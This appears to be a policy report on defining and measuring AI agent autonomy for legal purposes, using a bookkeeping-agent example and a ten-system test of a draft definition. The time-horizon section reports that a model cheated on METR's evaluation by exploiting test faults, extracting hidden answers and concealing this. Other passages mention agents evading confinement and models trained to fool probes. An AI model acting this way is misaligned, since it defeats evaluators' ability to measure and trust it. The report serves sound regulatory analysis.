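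A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. For most systems trained by trial and error, they likewise consider the training process an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

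The bookkeeping agent is harder to classify. Suppose the software firm changes the payment tool to pay at the end of the month and adds a second tool that pays immediately. If the scaffold sends the model accurate descriptions of both, the model will probably call the new tool for an overdue invoice, and the system appears to adapt. If the description of the old tool stays the same, the model will probably keep calling the old tool. That wouldn't show that the system can't adapt, because the test applies only when the system can learn of the change.

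Experts could dispute even the successful case, because the model's parameters never changed. One could testify that the model applies a single fixed rule for turning text into output, and that only the text changed. Another could testify that the system learns about the world through the tool descriptions, and that its rule for paying invoices did change. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes, so both experts could be applying the method properly.

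A court would also have to decide whether to count the creation process. If it did, almost any carefully designed product might qualify, including the thermostat, but otherwise a builder could argue that a frozen model is never an agent. Formal theory offers no agreed answer. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets out a rival approach based on whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs used to solve a decision problem, regardless of how the system came about. On that approach, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting.

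The experiments would also be difficult to run. Someone would have to change the effects of the agent's actions, let the agent learn about the change and observe it again, perhaps after the provider had withdrawn the model. Kenton and colleagues claim only that their procedure works in principle and under certain assumptions. In one of their examples, the algorithm wrongly merges a human and a robot that share a goal into a single agent. A court would face a similar situation whenever a user and an agent pursued the same goal, and it would need to tell their actions apart.

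The causal test is more promising as expert evidence on a narrower question, such as whether a system was steering its users. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that uses a model of its users to predict clicks and choose content. An earlier analysis had concluded that this design gave the system no incentive to manipulate opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that if developers build the user model from past clicks, as is common, the recommender's policy can depend on how its content changes people's opinions. That finding could matter in a lawsuit, but a software firm could not use it to determine whether it had to register its product.

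### How much the user does, and how much the agent can do

Autonomy is easier to observe if it refers to the user's part in the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They describe five roles for the user, from least to most autonomy for the agent. With the bookkeeping agent, the roles might work as follows:

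- **Operator:** the bookkeeper runs the whole task and asks the agent for help with particular steps, such as finding an invoice.
- **Collaborator:** the bookkeeper and the agent divide the work, and the bookkeeper can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent plans and does the work but asks for guidance, such as which supplier matters most.
- **Approver:** the agent asks only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential, such as making a payment.
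- **Observer:** the agent does everything, and the bookkeeper can only read the log or use an emergency off-switch.

The agent asks for confirmation before it pays, so the bookkeeper is an approver. That puts the agent at the fourth of Feng's five levels but the second of Singapore's four. A statute that referred to "level 4 autonomy" would be close to meaningless unless it named and reproduced a scale.

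Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, which does not simply follow from the model's capability. A developer may require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended all day. Like Singapore's framework, they distinguish autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do, which they call agency. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes thousands of sums without supervision.

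Feng and colleagues propose that a government body, non-profit or company issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply for renewal. This addresses the problem of profiles that change after launch, but it could be expensive for developers who alter their tools every week. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates.

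A certificate would not stop users from clicking confirmations without reading them, a problem Feng and colleagues also recognise. They compare an agent that can earn revenue by itself with one that needs a single approval to do so. The two are at different levels, but their risks are similar.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps these five levels of autonomy and adds a separate five-level scale for what an agent can do.

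| Level | Scope of action | Bookkeeping example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model only | Works on text that someone supplies | Summarises a pasted invoice |
| 2. Internal | Uses safe local tools with no outside access | Checks that the figures add up |
| 3. Read-only | Reads outside sources but cannot change them | Looks up the supplier's company record |
| 4. Reversible | Makes outside changes that are cheap to undo | Drafts a payment for someone to release |
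| 5. Commit | Makes outside changes that are costly to undo | Sends £640 to the supplier |

On this scale, who approved an action doesn't affect whether it can be undone. The bookkeeping agent stays at level 5 even if it asks for confirmation, because the money is just as hard to recover. A builder could lower the agent's autonomy by adding a confirmation button, but would have to remove or restrict the payment tool to reduce its scope of action. A legal definition based on scope of action would therefore be much harder to evade than one based on autonomy.

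Safin and Balta argue that in regulated settings, the more autonomy an agent has, the less it should be able to do, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. An agent that scans new legislation unattended and posts summaries to an internal dashboard may be acceptable, and so may one that updates official records only when a person triggers each step. They regard an agent that files contracts without sign-off as the hardest to justify. The argument is sensible, but the curves they draw to illustrate it are only a sketch, and a regulator couldn't use them to decide where to set a limit.

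The scope scale also has weaknesses. Reading can cause harm, since an agent that searches the web can reveal a customer's details in its search terms, and nobody can undo that. The top level covers both a £5 payment and a £500,000 one. How easily an action can be reversed may depend on someone else's policy, such as whether the bank recalls mistaken transfers. A legal version would need to account for the data an agent can read and the amounts it can spend.

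### Judging agency after harm

Courts that rule on harm after it happens don't need a threshold that a builder could have checked before launch. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way for American courts to use a system's behaviour and design as evidence about the people responsible for it. They do not want the law to treat AI as a person. They worry that developers and users can use a system's independence to avoid liability, by arguing that they neither intended nor foresaw what it did.

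To assess legal fault, the proposal uses a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. If the bookkeeping agent paid a forged invoice, a court would examine what the firm had built the agent to achieve, whether the agent had flagged the new account number as suspicious in its logs, and whether the firm could reasonably have added a better check.

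For the standard of care, Mukherjee and Chang draw on an established formula from American negligence law. A party is at fault if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

If one payment in 10,000 goes to a forger and the average loss is £640, the expected loss is 6.4p per payment. A confirmation that takes ten seconds of a bookkeeper's time at £18 an hour costs 5p. Leaving out the confirmation would therefore be unreasonable, assuming the bookkeeper would spot the forgery.

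To divide responsibility among several parties, Mukherjee and Chang draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. Each arrow represents an influence, such as a design choice or an instruction, and the court judges whether its legal weight is heavy, moderate or light. In their main example, a user asks one agent for a market report, and it creates other agents that reproduce protected material on a large scale. The agents cannot be sued, so the court has to trace the copying back to the user's instruction and the developer's design. If the developer had installed an easily bypassed safety filter when better ones were available, the court would give the influence of that design choice heavy weight.

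The approach seems workable because much of the evidence already exists in instructions, logs and safety settings. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court declined to dismiss claims against a chatbot company and considered design features such as the lack of age checks. But their proxy for foresight could reach too far. They suggest that a developer who trains a model on material describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of that risk. A model trained on much of the internet has probably processed descriptions of almost every kind of fraud, so nearly any harm could count as foreseeable. They leave the limits of this principle to the courts.

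Using logs as evidence might also discourage companies from recording risks, unless the law separately required them to keep records. Mukherjee and Chang present their framework as a complement to rules that apply before harm, such as those in the EU's AI Act. The framework can help a court decide who was at fault, but it doesn't specify in advance which safeguards the law requires of the software firm.

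### A scale or a yes-or-no line

If agency is a matter of degree, as Shavit and colleagues hold, the law could use a scale instead of a single threshold. This would let it match duties to risks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different systems, burdening harmless ones and leaving dangerous ones with too little oversight. They suggest periodic review for an agent that automates a single task. For a highly autonomous agent, they suggest continuous monitoring and a way to override it. A scale also works better when systems change, because adding a tool moves a system up a level instead of suddenly subjecting its builder to the whole law.

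Supporters of a yes-or-no definition can reply that most legal duties are also yes-or-no. A firm either has to register its agent or doesn't, and a judge must decide whether it broke the law. A five-level scale replaces the single line between agents and other systems with several, each open to dispute. The levels can also be vague. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's third level of autonomy covers systems that perform "the majority of tasks independently" but need human input for "critical determinations". Two inspectors could easily disagree about which tasks to count and which determinations are critical. A single line is cheaper to apply, and a small business can find out where it stands without hiring an assessor.

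The graded approach describes the technology more accurately, but it is not necessarily the better legal test. Its main advantage is that mistakes in classifying a system matter less when each step up the scale adds only a modest duty. That advantage disappears if one step triggers most of the law, because builders will then design their products to stay just below it. Some duties don't need steps. For example, a legislator could require insurance in proportion to the amount an agent can spend, which would not require agreement on levels of autonomy.

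A law could also combine the two approaches, using a simple test to decide whether it applies and scales to determine how much it requires. Arguments about degree would then arise only for systems that the law already covers. The law would also depend mostly on the initial test, which has to check something an inspector can verify.

### A theory of agency or a list of permissions

That initial test could use a list of risky permissions, such as making payments, deleting records or sending messages to strangers, instead of a theory of agency. Engineers and lawyers would then not have to agree on whether a model plans, intends or pursues anything. Research gives this view considerable support. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find that the same model's profile varies with its tools and environment, and Safin and Balta's scope of action is already close to a ranked list of permissions.

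A list alone, however, gives no reason to treat the bookkeeping agent differently from the rent script, since both have permission to pay. A programmer chose the script's payee and amount, while the model's output determines the agent's. Chan and colleagues call this property of the agent underspecification. To distinguish the two programs, the legislator would need at least this one idea from the theory of agency. Otherwise the law would have to regulate all software that can make payments, including a great many ordinary programs.

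Some permissions are also too general to list usefully. An agent that can run code or control a web browser may be able to make payments, delete data and send messages without a separate tool for each. Listing "running code" would cover such agents, but it would also cover a model that only does arithmetic in a sealed environment. To distinguish the two, a regulator has to consider what the agent can affect, which directness of impact and efficacy both describe.

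Theory also matters if an agent does not stay within its permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents circumventing the measures that confine them. A list shows what a builder has enabled, but not how hard a system might work to get around a restriction. Evidence of goal-directedness or long-term planning would be relevant to that risk, although it belongs in safety testing more than in the definition of who must comply.

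The law therefore seems to need only a small part of the theory. A workable starting definition would cover a system if a model's output selects its actions while it is running, software can carry out those actions, and at least one of them is on a list of risky permissions. An inspector could check all three conditions from the code and credentials. Autonomy would affect how strict the duties were but not whether they applied, so the software firm could not escape the law by adding a confirmation button.

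## Measuring agency well enough to enforce a rule

A list of permissions can settle whether a law covers a system, but if duties grow stricter with autonomy, someone has to measure autonomy. If a law demanded round-the-clock monitoring above a certain level, a firm just over the line would have good reason to hire an expert and contest its score. Two competent testers should therefore reach similar scores, using access that the law can secure for them. It should also be hard for a builder to lower the score without making the agent safer.

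No agreed measure meets these conditions. Lassiter and Bent found no standard repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics. They also note that the benchmarks on one prominent agent leaderboard test specific skills, such as competitive programming, rather than the properties that make a system an agent. Researchers have tried four approaches, which need different kinds of access.

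| Method | What the tester examines | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | The scaffold's code and settings | The builder, or an inspector with the source code |
| Internal measurement | The numbers inside the model as it runs | The model provider, or anyone with an open-weight model |
| Behavioural tests | Performance on set tasks | Anyone who can run the model or agent in a test environment |
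| Deployment logs | Records of real use | Whoever keeps the logs |

### Reading the scaffold's code

An inspector can judge part of an agent's autonomy without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rated each of five attributes at one of three levels. Two attributes, actions and environment, determine an agent's possible impact. The other three determine how well people can oversee it: orchestration (how its steps or sub-agents fit together), human involvement and observability.

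Raters look for particular settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has three values. An agent set to "always" asks for a person's input after every step and gets the lowest autonomy rating. An agent set to "terminate" runs until a person stops it and gets the middle rating, and an agent set to "never" gets the highest. Three researchers rated ten applications and then agreed on the ratings.

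| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy | Applications rated highest | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Runs any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Sealed off from the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
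| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No set limit | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | None | 0.47 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Over all five attributes it was 0.64, which is respectable for a pilot. But it was lowest, at 0.30, for actions, the attribute that matters most to a law based on permissions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often add their own tools or another framework, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do. Kappa also tends to be low when most items get the same rating, as they did here, so the raters may have disagreed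 about actions less often than one would expect from a kappa of 0.30.

The levels are a bigger problem than the raters. The bookkeeping agent can spend £1,000 at a time, but it would get only the middle rating for actions because it has two tools for specific actions. A program that runs code to draw charts would get the highest rating. An inspector would probably find it easier to answer a narrower question, such as whether the code can make a payment, and the answer would be more useful.

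Human involvement is also harder to judge from code than one would expect from the agreement of 0.65. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent involves a person while the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. Yet the consensus rating for human involvement was the highest level of autonomy for Dream Team and the lowest for GraphRAG. The person may well play a different part in each, but a builder whose application received the higher rating would surely ask for the lower one.

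To use this method, an inspector needs the builder's source code, which most companies would provide only if a law compelled them to. The model provider can't supply it. The builder could also show the inspector one configuration and run another, for example by having the program download its approval settings at each start. Settings can also mislead an inspector when the builder doesn't intend it. An AutoGen agent set to "always" can still carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply.

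Code inspection is cheap and avoids the danger of running a harmful agent to see what it does. It may also work at scale, because most of the ten applications kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight. Composio was an exception, consistently overriding the default that isolates an agent's code from the rest of the machine it runs on. A regulator who knew a popular framework's defaults could concentrate on builders who had changed them.

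### Probing the model's internals

Code inspection cannot show how a model will respond to an obstacle or an ambiguous instruction. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure such tendencies inside the model. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, whatever the task at hand requires.
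- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

Their instrument is a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

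score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. To build a probe for goal persistence, researchers would collect activations from cases where the model kept trying after a failed payment and cases where it gave up. They would adjust the weights until the scores separated the two groups. A high score on new activations would suggest persistence.

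Boddy and Joseph also want to use probes for control, with what they call "agency sliders". Someone would choose a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and software would add a multiple of a learned pattern to the model's activations until the probe's score reached the target. They suggest that regulators could then require tests before release, set limits for particular industries and prohibit further development or deployment above a certain level of agency. Insurers could base premiums on the same scores.

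No tested instrument exists yet for these measurements. The paper proposes the method but reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that the approach needs empirical validation across domains and types of agent. Its main precedent is a project that used probes to read and adjust a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Those are facts about a person, and an agent's tendency to persist may not be represented as simply.

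Later work gives some reason for doubt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight OpenAI model steer through small mazes, and trained probes on the model's activations to predict what each square contained. On an 11 × 11 grid, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. A small neural network, which can combine the same activations in more complicated ways, was right 75.7% of the time, so the activations contained much information that the linear probe missed.

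The neural network's accuracy also fell from 75% before the model began its written reasoning to 60% after, so a legal test would have to specify when to take the reading. In a preliminary experiment, Arghal and colleagues also found that changing the activations in a single layer did not alter the model's choices, whereas changing all the layers at once could. A slider that worked on a few layers might therefore change the probe's score without changing the agent's behaviour. Their probes looked for positions in a maze, so the results don't show that a probe for persistence would fail, but lawmakers should see one work before they write it into law.

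Preference rigidity may not be a single quantity. In a behavioural test, *Right vs. Right* (2024) first had models choose between two actions that served conflicting values, then added an instruction to favour the other value and counted how often each model switched. A model's rigidity varied with the pair of values, so an average could hide a strong preference in the area a regulator cared about.

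A ceiling on agency also needs a consistent unit of measurement. Boddy and Joseph propose to calibrate their sliders by how widely the probe's scores vary on a standard set of examples, and they expect the settings to mean the same thing across models. But if one model's behaviour varied far more than another's, the same step on the slider could change the first model's behaviour a lot and the second's very little. A ceiling of 0.5 would then allow different amounts of agency in different products.

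Only someone with the model's parameters can run a probe, so the software firm in the bookkeeping example would have to rely on its provider. Boddy and Joseph argue that probes resist deception better than tests of a model's outputs, because the model may manipulate its outputs. That could be true of a model that hasn't been trained to lower its score on the probe, but a provider that knew which probe the regulator used could train the model to do so without necessarily making it less persistent.

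### Testing for goal-directedness

Behavioural tests examine what a system does, so they don't need its parameters. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to something if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much attributing a goal helps with that prediction.

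Suppose a mouse can go left or right and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. A tester first builds a model of a cheese-seeker that is right as often as the mouse and otherwise as random as possible. The tester then compares its predictions with those of a coin toss. For a single choice between n options, the formula is:

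MEG = average of [ln p − ln (1/n)]

where p is the probability that the cheese-seeking model gave to the option the mouse took. For this mouse, the result is:

(0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that ignored it would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

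The maximum score rises with the number of choices and options, so a threshold of 0.5 would be meaningless unless the law also specified the task. The score also depends on how easy the task is. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues found that a perfect player's score fell as they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

Applying the measure to a commercial agent would be harder still. A tester must be able to run different strategies in the agent's environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. The tester must also guess which outcomes the agent might be pursuing, and the score can be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing one that was not measured. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

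Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a test for language models that separates effort from skill. They define goal-directedness (GD) as:

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full capability − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, though every measurement contains some error. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model's skill at measuring single blocks implies it could average 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its GD is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. A low-skilled model can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

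Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. A common failing was measuring each block fewer times when this was part of a larger task. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a real property of the models. But all eight models are now old, and the experiments used simple block-stacking tasks and no elaborate scaffolds.

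The score also depends on the instructions the model is given. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. A builder could lower the score by adding a discouraging line to the instructions for the test, then delete it before launch.

A deeper objection to using GD as a legal limit is that a high score is often desirable. If the bookkeeping agent checked a supplier's account number twice before paying, it would score higher than one that only glanced at it, so a ceiling on GD would penalise the more careful agent. Regulators are more likely to worry about a system that pursues something other than its assigned goal, but this test covers only the goal in the prompt.

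Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing in some of their mazes. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The distraction was harmless, but a test that recorded only whether the model reached the exit would have missed it, because the model did reach the exit in 98.9% of runs.

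### Time horizons and a 40-hour threshold

The best-known behavioural measure for agents is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model runs, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

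A legislator could try to write a time horizon into a statute, for example by requiring a licence for any model with a 50% time horizon of more than 40 hours, about a working week. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such a law might fail (METR, 2026).

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. METR had to decide how to treat those attempts, and R&D World reports how each choice affected the estimate.

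| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Result under a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | No licence needed |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours | Licence needed, on the central estimate |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Licence needed |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is well outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. The middle one lacks data for several of the longest tasks, because METR had to discard the attempts in which the model cheated. The interval is so wide that a regulator couldn't show that the model's horizon was above 40 hours and OpenAI couldn't show that it was below, so the outcome would depend on which of them had the burden of proof.

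The legislature could remove the ambiguity by writing METR's usual rule into the statute. GPT-5.6 Sol would then score 11.3 hours and would not need a licence. But the rule would reward cheating, because a model that cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly would get a lower score. Counting cheating as success could classify a model as highly capable because it had found the answers. A better rule might treat frequent cheating as grounds for closer examination, whatever the time horizon. It would still depend on detecting the cheating. METR could examine the model's raw reasoning, an advantage that ordinary API customers may not have.

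Even without cheating, 40 hours would be a poor choice of threshold. METR's longest tasks take a person about a day, so an estimate of 40 hours is an extrapolation from shorter ones. Lower thresholds can also be hard to enforce, because the estimates are imprecise. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A four-hour threshold would have fallen inside that range, leaving it unclear whether the model exceeded it.

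The 50% success rate is a convention, too, and lawmakers would need to justify using it. Few shops would keep a bookkeeping agent that failed at half its tasks, but a criminal might be satisfied with one successful break-in out of ten. A model's skill at software tasks also doesn't show how it would handle a suspicious invoice.

The terms on which evaluators get access to models would also need to change. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a second version without its usual guardrails, and written answers to questions about risk. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. A regulator could hardly enforce a threshold if the company being tested had a say in what the regulator published.

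### Records of real use

All these methods assess an agent in arranged conditions. Deployment logs record what it does in actual use, including how long it runs and how often people intervene. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines traffic on the company's public API and in Claude Code, its coding agent.

The study measures how long Claude Code works before returning control to the user, a period called a turn. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But Anthropic reports that between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Regulators would have missed this near doubling of autonomy under a rule based on the typical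 turn, but could have detected it under one based on the longest turns.

Users were responsible for some of that change. The increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study. An agent could therefore cross a legal threshold because its users had grown more confident, even if its builder changed nothing. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates depend on an agent's design, so they would not reflect this.

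People also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. For experienced users, one summary of the study (the wiki) gives a figure of over 40%, and another (Latent Space) gives over 50%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they had stopped approving each action and started stepping in when something needed correcting.

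The number of approvals is therefore weak evidence of oversight. Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. A bookkeeper might approve no payments in advance but stop two bad ones a week by watching the log. Under a law that required a minimum number of approvals, this would count as no oversight.

Logs also give very different results from capability tests. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compares a METR time horizon of nearly five hours with its own 99.9th percentile run time of about 42 minutes, and explains that the two are not directly comparable. METR measures the difficulty of a task in an idealised setting without human interaction, whereas Anthropic measures how long its agent runs while users interrupt it and it pauses to ask questions. A statute that referred to "autonomous operation for more than one hour" would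 need to specify which measure applies.

Who holds the logs depends on who runs the scaffold. Anthropic can follow a whole task in Claude Code, which is its own product. On its public API, it could analyse only individual actions, not how they fitted together, so a provider can learn little from its records about how long a customer's agent runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* instead uses customers' records, measuring the length of turns from telemetry that Claude Code generates for the organisations using it. Jellyfish sells software to such organisations, but its study shows that a deployer could produce the evidence.

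A deployer could also manipulate the measured length of a turn. Jellyfish counts a turn as the activity between two human inputs, so a script that typed "continue" every ten minutes would turn an overnight run into dozens of short turns. Duration is also a doubtful guide to harm, because the bookkeeping agent can send £640 to a forger in a few seconds, while an agent that reads market reports all night may do no damage.

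### Why a model's score does not fix an agent's score

The scaffold can raise or lower what a model achieves, so a regulator that measured each model once and applied the result to every agent built on it would often get the wrong answer. This approach would, however, be far cheaper than testing thousands of products.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a builder adds software that catches and corrects half of the mistakes, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. The model hasn't changed, but the agent would now pass a test that requires 50% success on this task. Another builder could run the same model in software that always stops after five steps, and that agent would never finish the task.

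METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply to the model in METR's own scaffold. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, the scaffold behind OpenAI's coding product, and a full evaluation in that scaffold might have produced different numbers. Neither result would apply to the model inside the software firm's bookkeeping product.

Autonomy varies even more freely than performance, because the developer chooses it. Feng and colleagues imagine a research assistant that has the same model, tools and computer at all five of their autonomy levels. Testing the model's capabilities would not show whether the assistant only suggests search terms or plans and does the research itself, so they want evaluators to measure autonomy separately, with a user taking part in the test.

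A model's score reflects permissions least of all. If the software firm raised the payment limit from £1,000 to £100,000, every measurement of the underlying model would stay the same. An inspector could see the change immediately in the code, and could repeat the check whenever the firm released a new version. Time horizons and goal-directedness tests cost more and leave more room for dispute, so they are better suited to deciding which models deserve closer study than whether a particular firm has broken the law.

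## Testing a draft definition on ten systems

A definition that an inspector can check from a builder's code may still include harmless software and miss dangerous software. The surest way to find out is to apply it to particular systems. The draft below is an illustration made up for this test, and it comes from no statute or bill. Under it, an agent is software in which:

- (a) a model's output selects the next action;
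- (b) the software can carry out actions that change something outside itself; and
- (c) it can take more than N such actions in a row without a person approving each one.

Part (c) goes beyond a test based on permissions because many people would say that software which asks before every step is not really acting by itself. The legislature would choose N. It starts here at 0, so a single unapproved change is enough to satisfy (c).

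### The ten cases

Counting the definition's mistakes requires deciding which systems it should cover, and that depends on the law's purpose. Suppose the definition triggers a duty on builders to record every action and provide an emergency stop. Four of the ten systems seem to need these safeguards: the refund bot, the coding agent in both settings, and the group of agents. The coding agent should be covered even with approvals on, because it is the same product and its builder has to add the recording before any user chooses a setting. The other six follow fixed rules, make only minor changes, supply information, or do nothing until somebody adds the missing parts.

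The coding agent in the table is Claude Code. In its Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The row with approvals off refers to its bypassPermissions mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes this mode as running everything without asking, except for a few actions, such as deleting a critical folder.

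The published scaffold is OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model of the user's choice to tools, stored memory, a scheduler and messaging channels. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on OpenClaw for two weeks, some of them sharing a chat server. The last row is based on these agents. Osmond and Jego point out that models that only message each other may have little effect on the world, so the agents in this row are assumed to have tools as well.

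Bold marks a wrong answer.

| System | Should the duty apply? | Draft, N = 0 | US "electronic agent" | EU "AI system" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| Spam filter | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Rule-based trading program | No | No | **Yes** | Probably not |
| Chatbot with web search | No | No | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Customer-service bot that can issue refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
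| Coding agent, approvals on | Yes | **No** | Yes, in part | Yes |
| Coding agent, approvals off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bare model API | No | No | **Yes** | Unclear |
| Published scaffold without a model | No | No | No | No |
| Group of agents passing work to one another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Wrong inclusions** | | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| **Omissions** | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The American definition, from the E-SIGN Act, wrongly includes the most systems. It covers a program that responds to "electronic records" without review, and the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines a record as almost any information that can be stored and retrieved, so emails and API requests both count. The thermostat qualifies because it initiates an action. E-SIGN's restriction to business, consumer and commercial transactions would exclude most thermostats, but it is not part of the definition of an electronic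 agent, so a drafter who copied only the definition would lose it.

The EU wording covers two systems that a definition of agents should clearly exclude, the spam filter and the chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) lists spam detection as an example of AI, and the chatbot qualifies because it infers its answers. Requiring a person's approval doesn't exclude a system, because under the guidelines a system that needs a person's input still has some independence if nobody specifies its output exactly.

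The EU answers for the trading program and the bare API are uncertain. The guidelines exclude software that only follows rules written by people, which should exclude the trading program. But they include expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have encoded, and a trading program could be described in the same way. They also list early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on the draft version, finds no obvious logic behind the examples. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), objects that the guidelines exclude some machine-learning systems merely because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. The bare API is uncertain because the Act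 regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and the guidelines don't examine the difference between a model and a system.

These doubts matter less under the EU's AI Act than they would under a law on agents. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so wrongly classifying a spam filter as an AI system usually creates no obligations for its maker. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically, as in this table.

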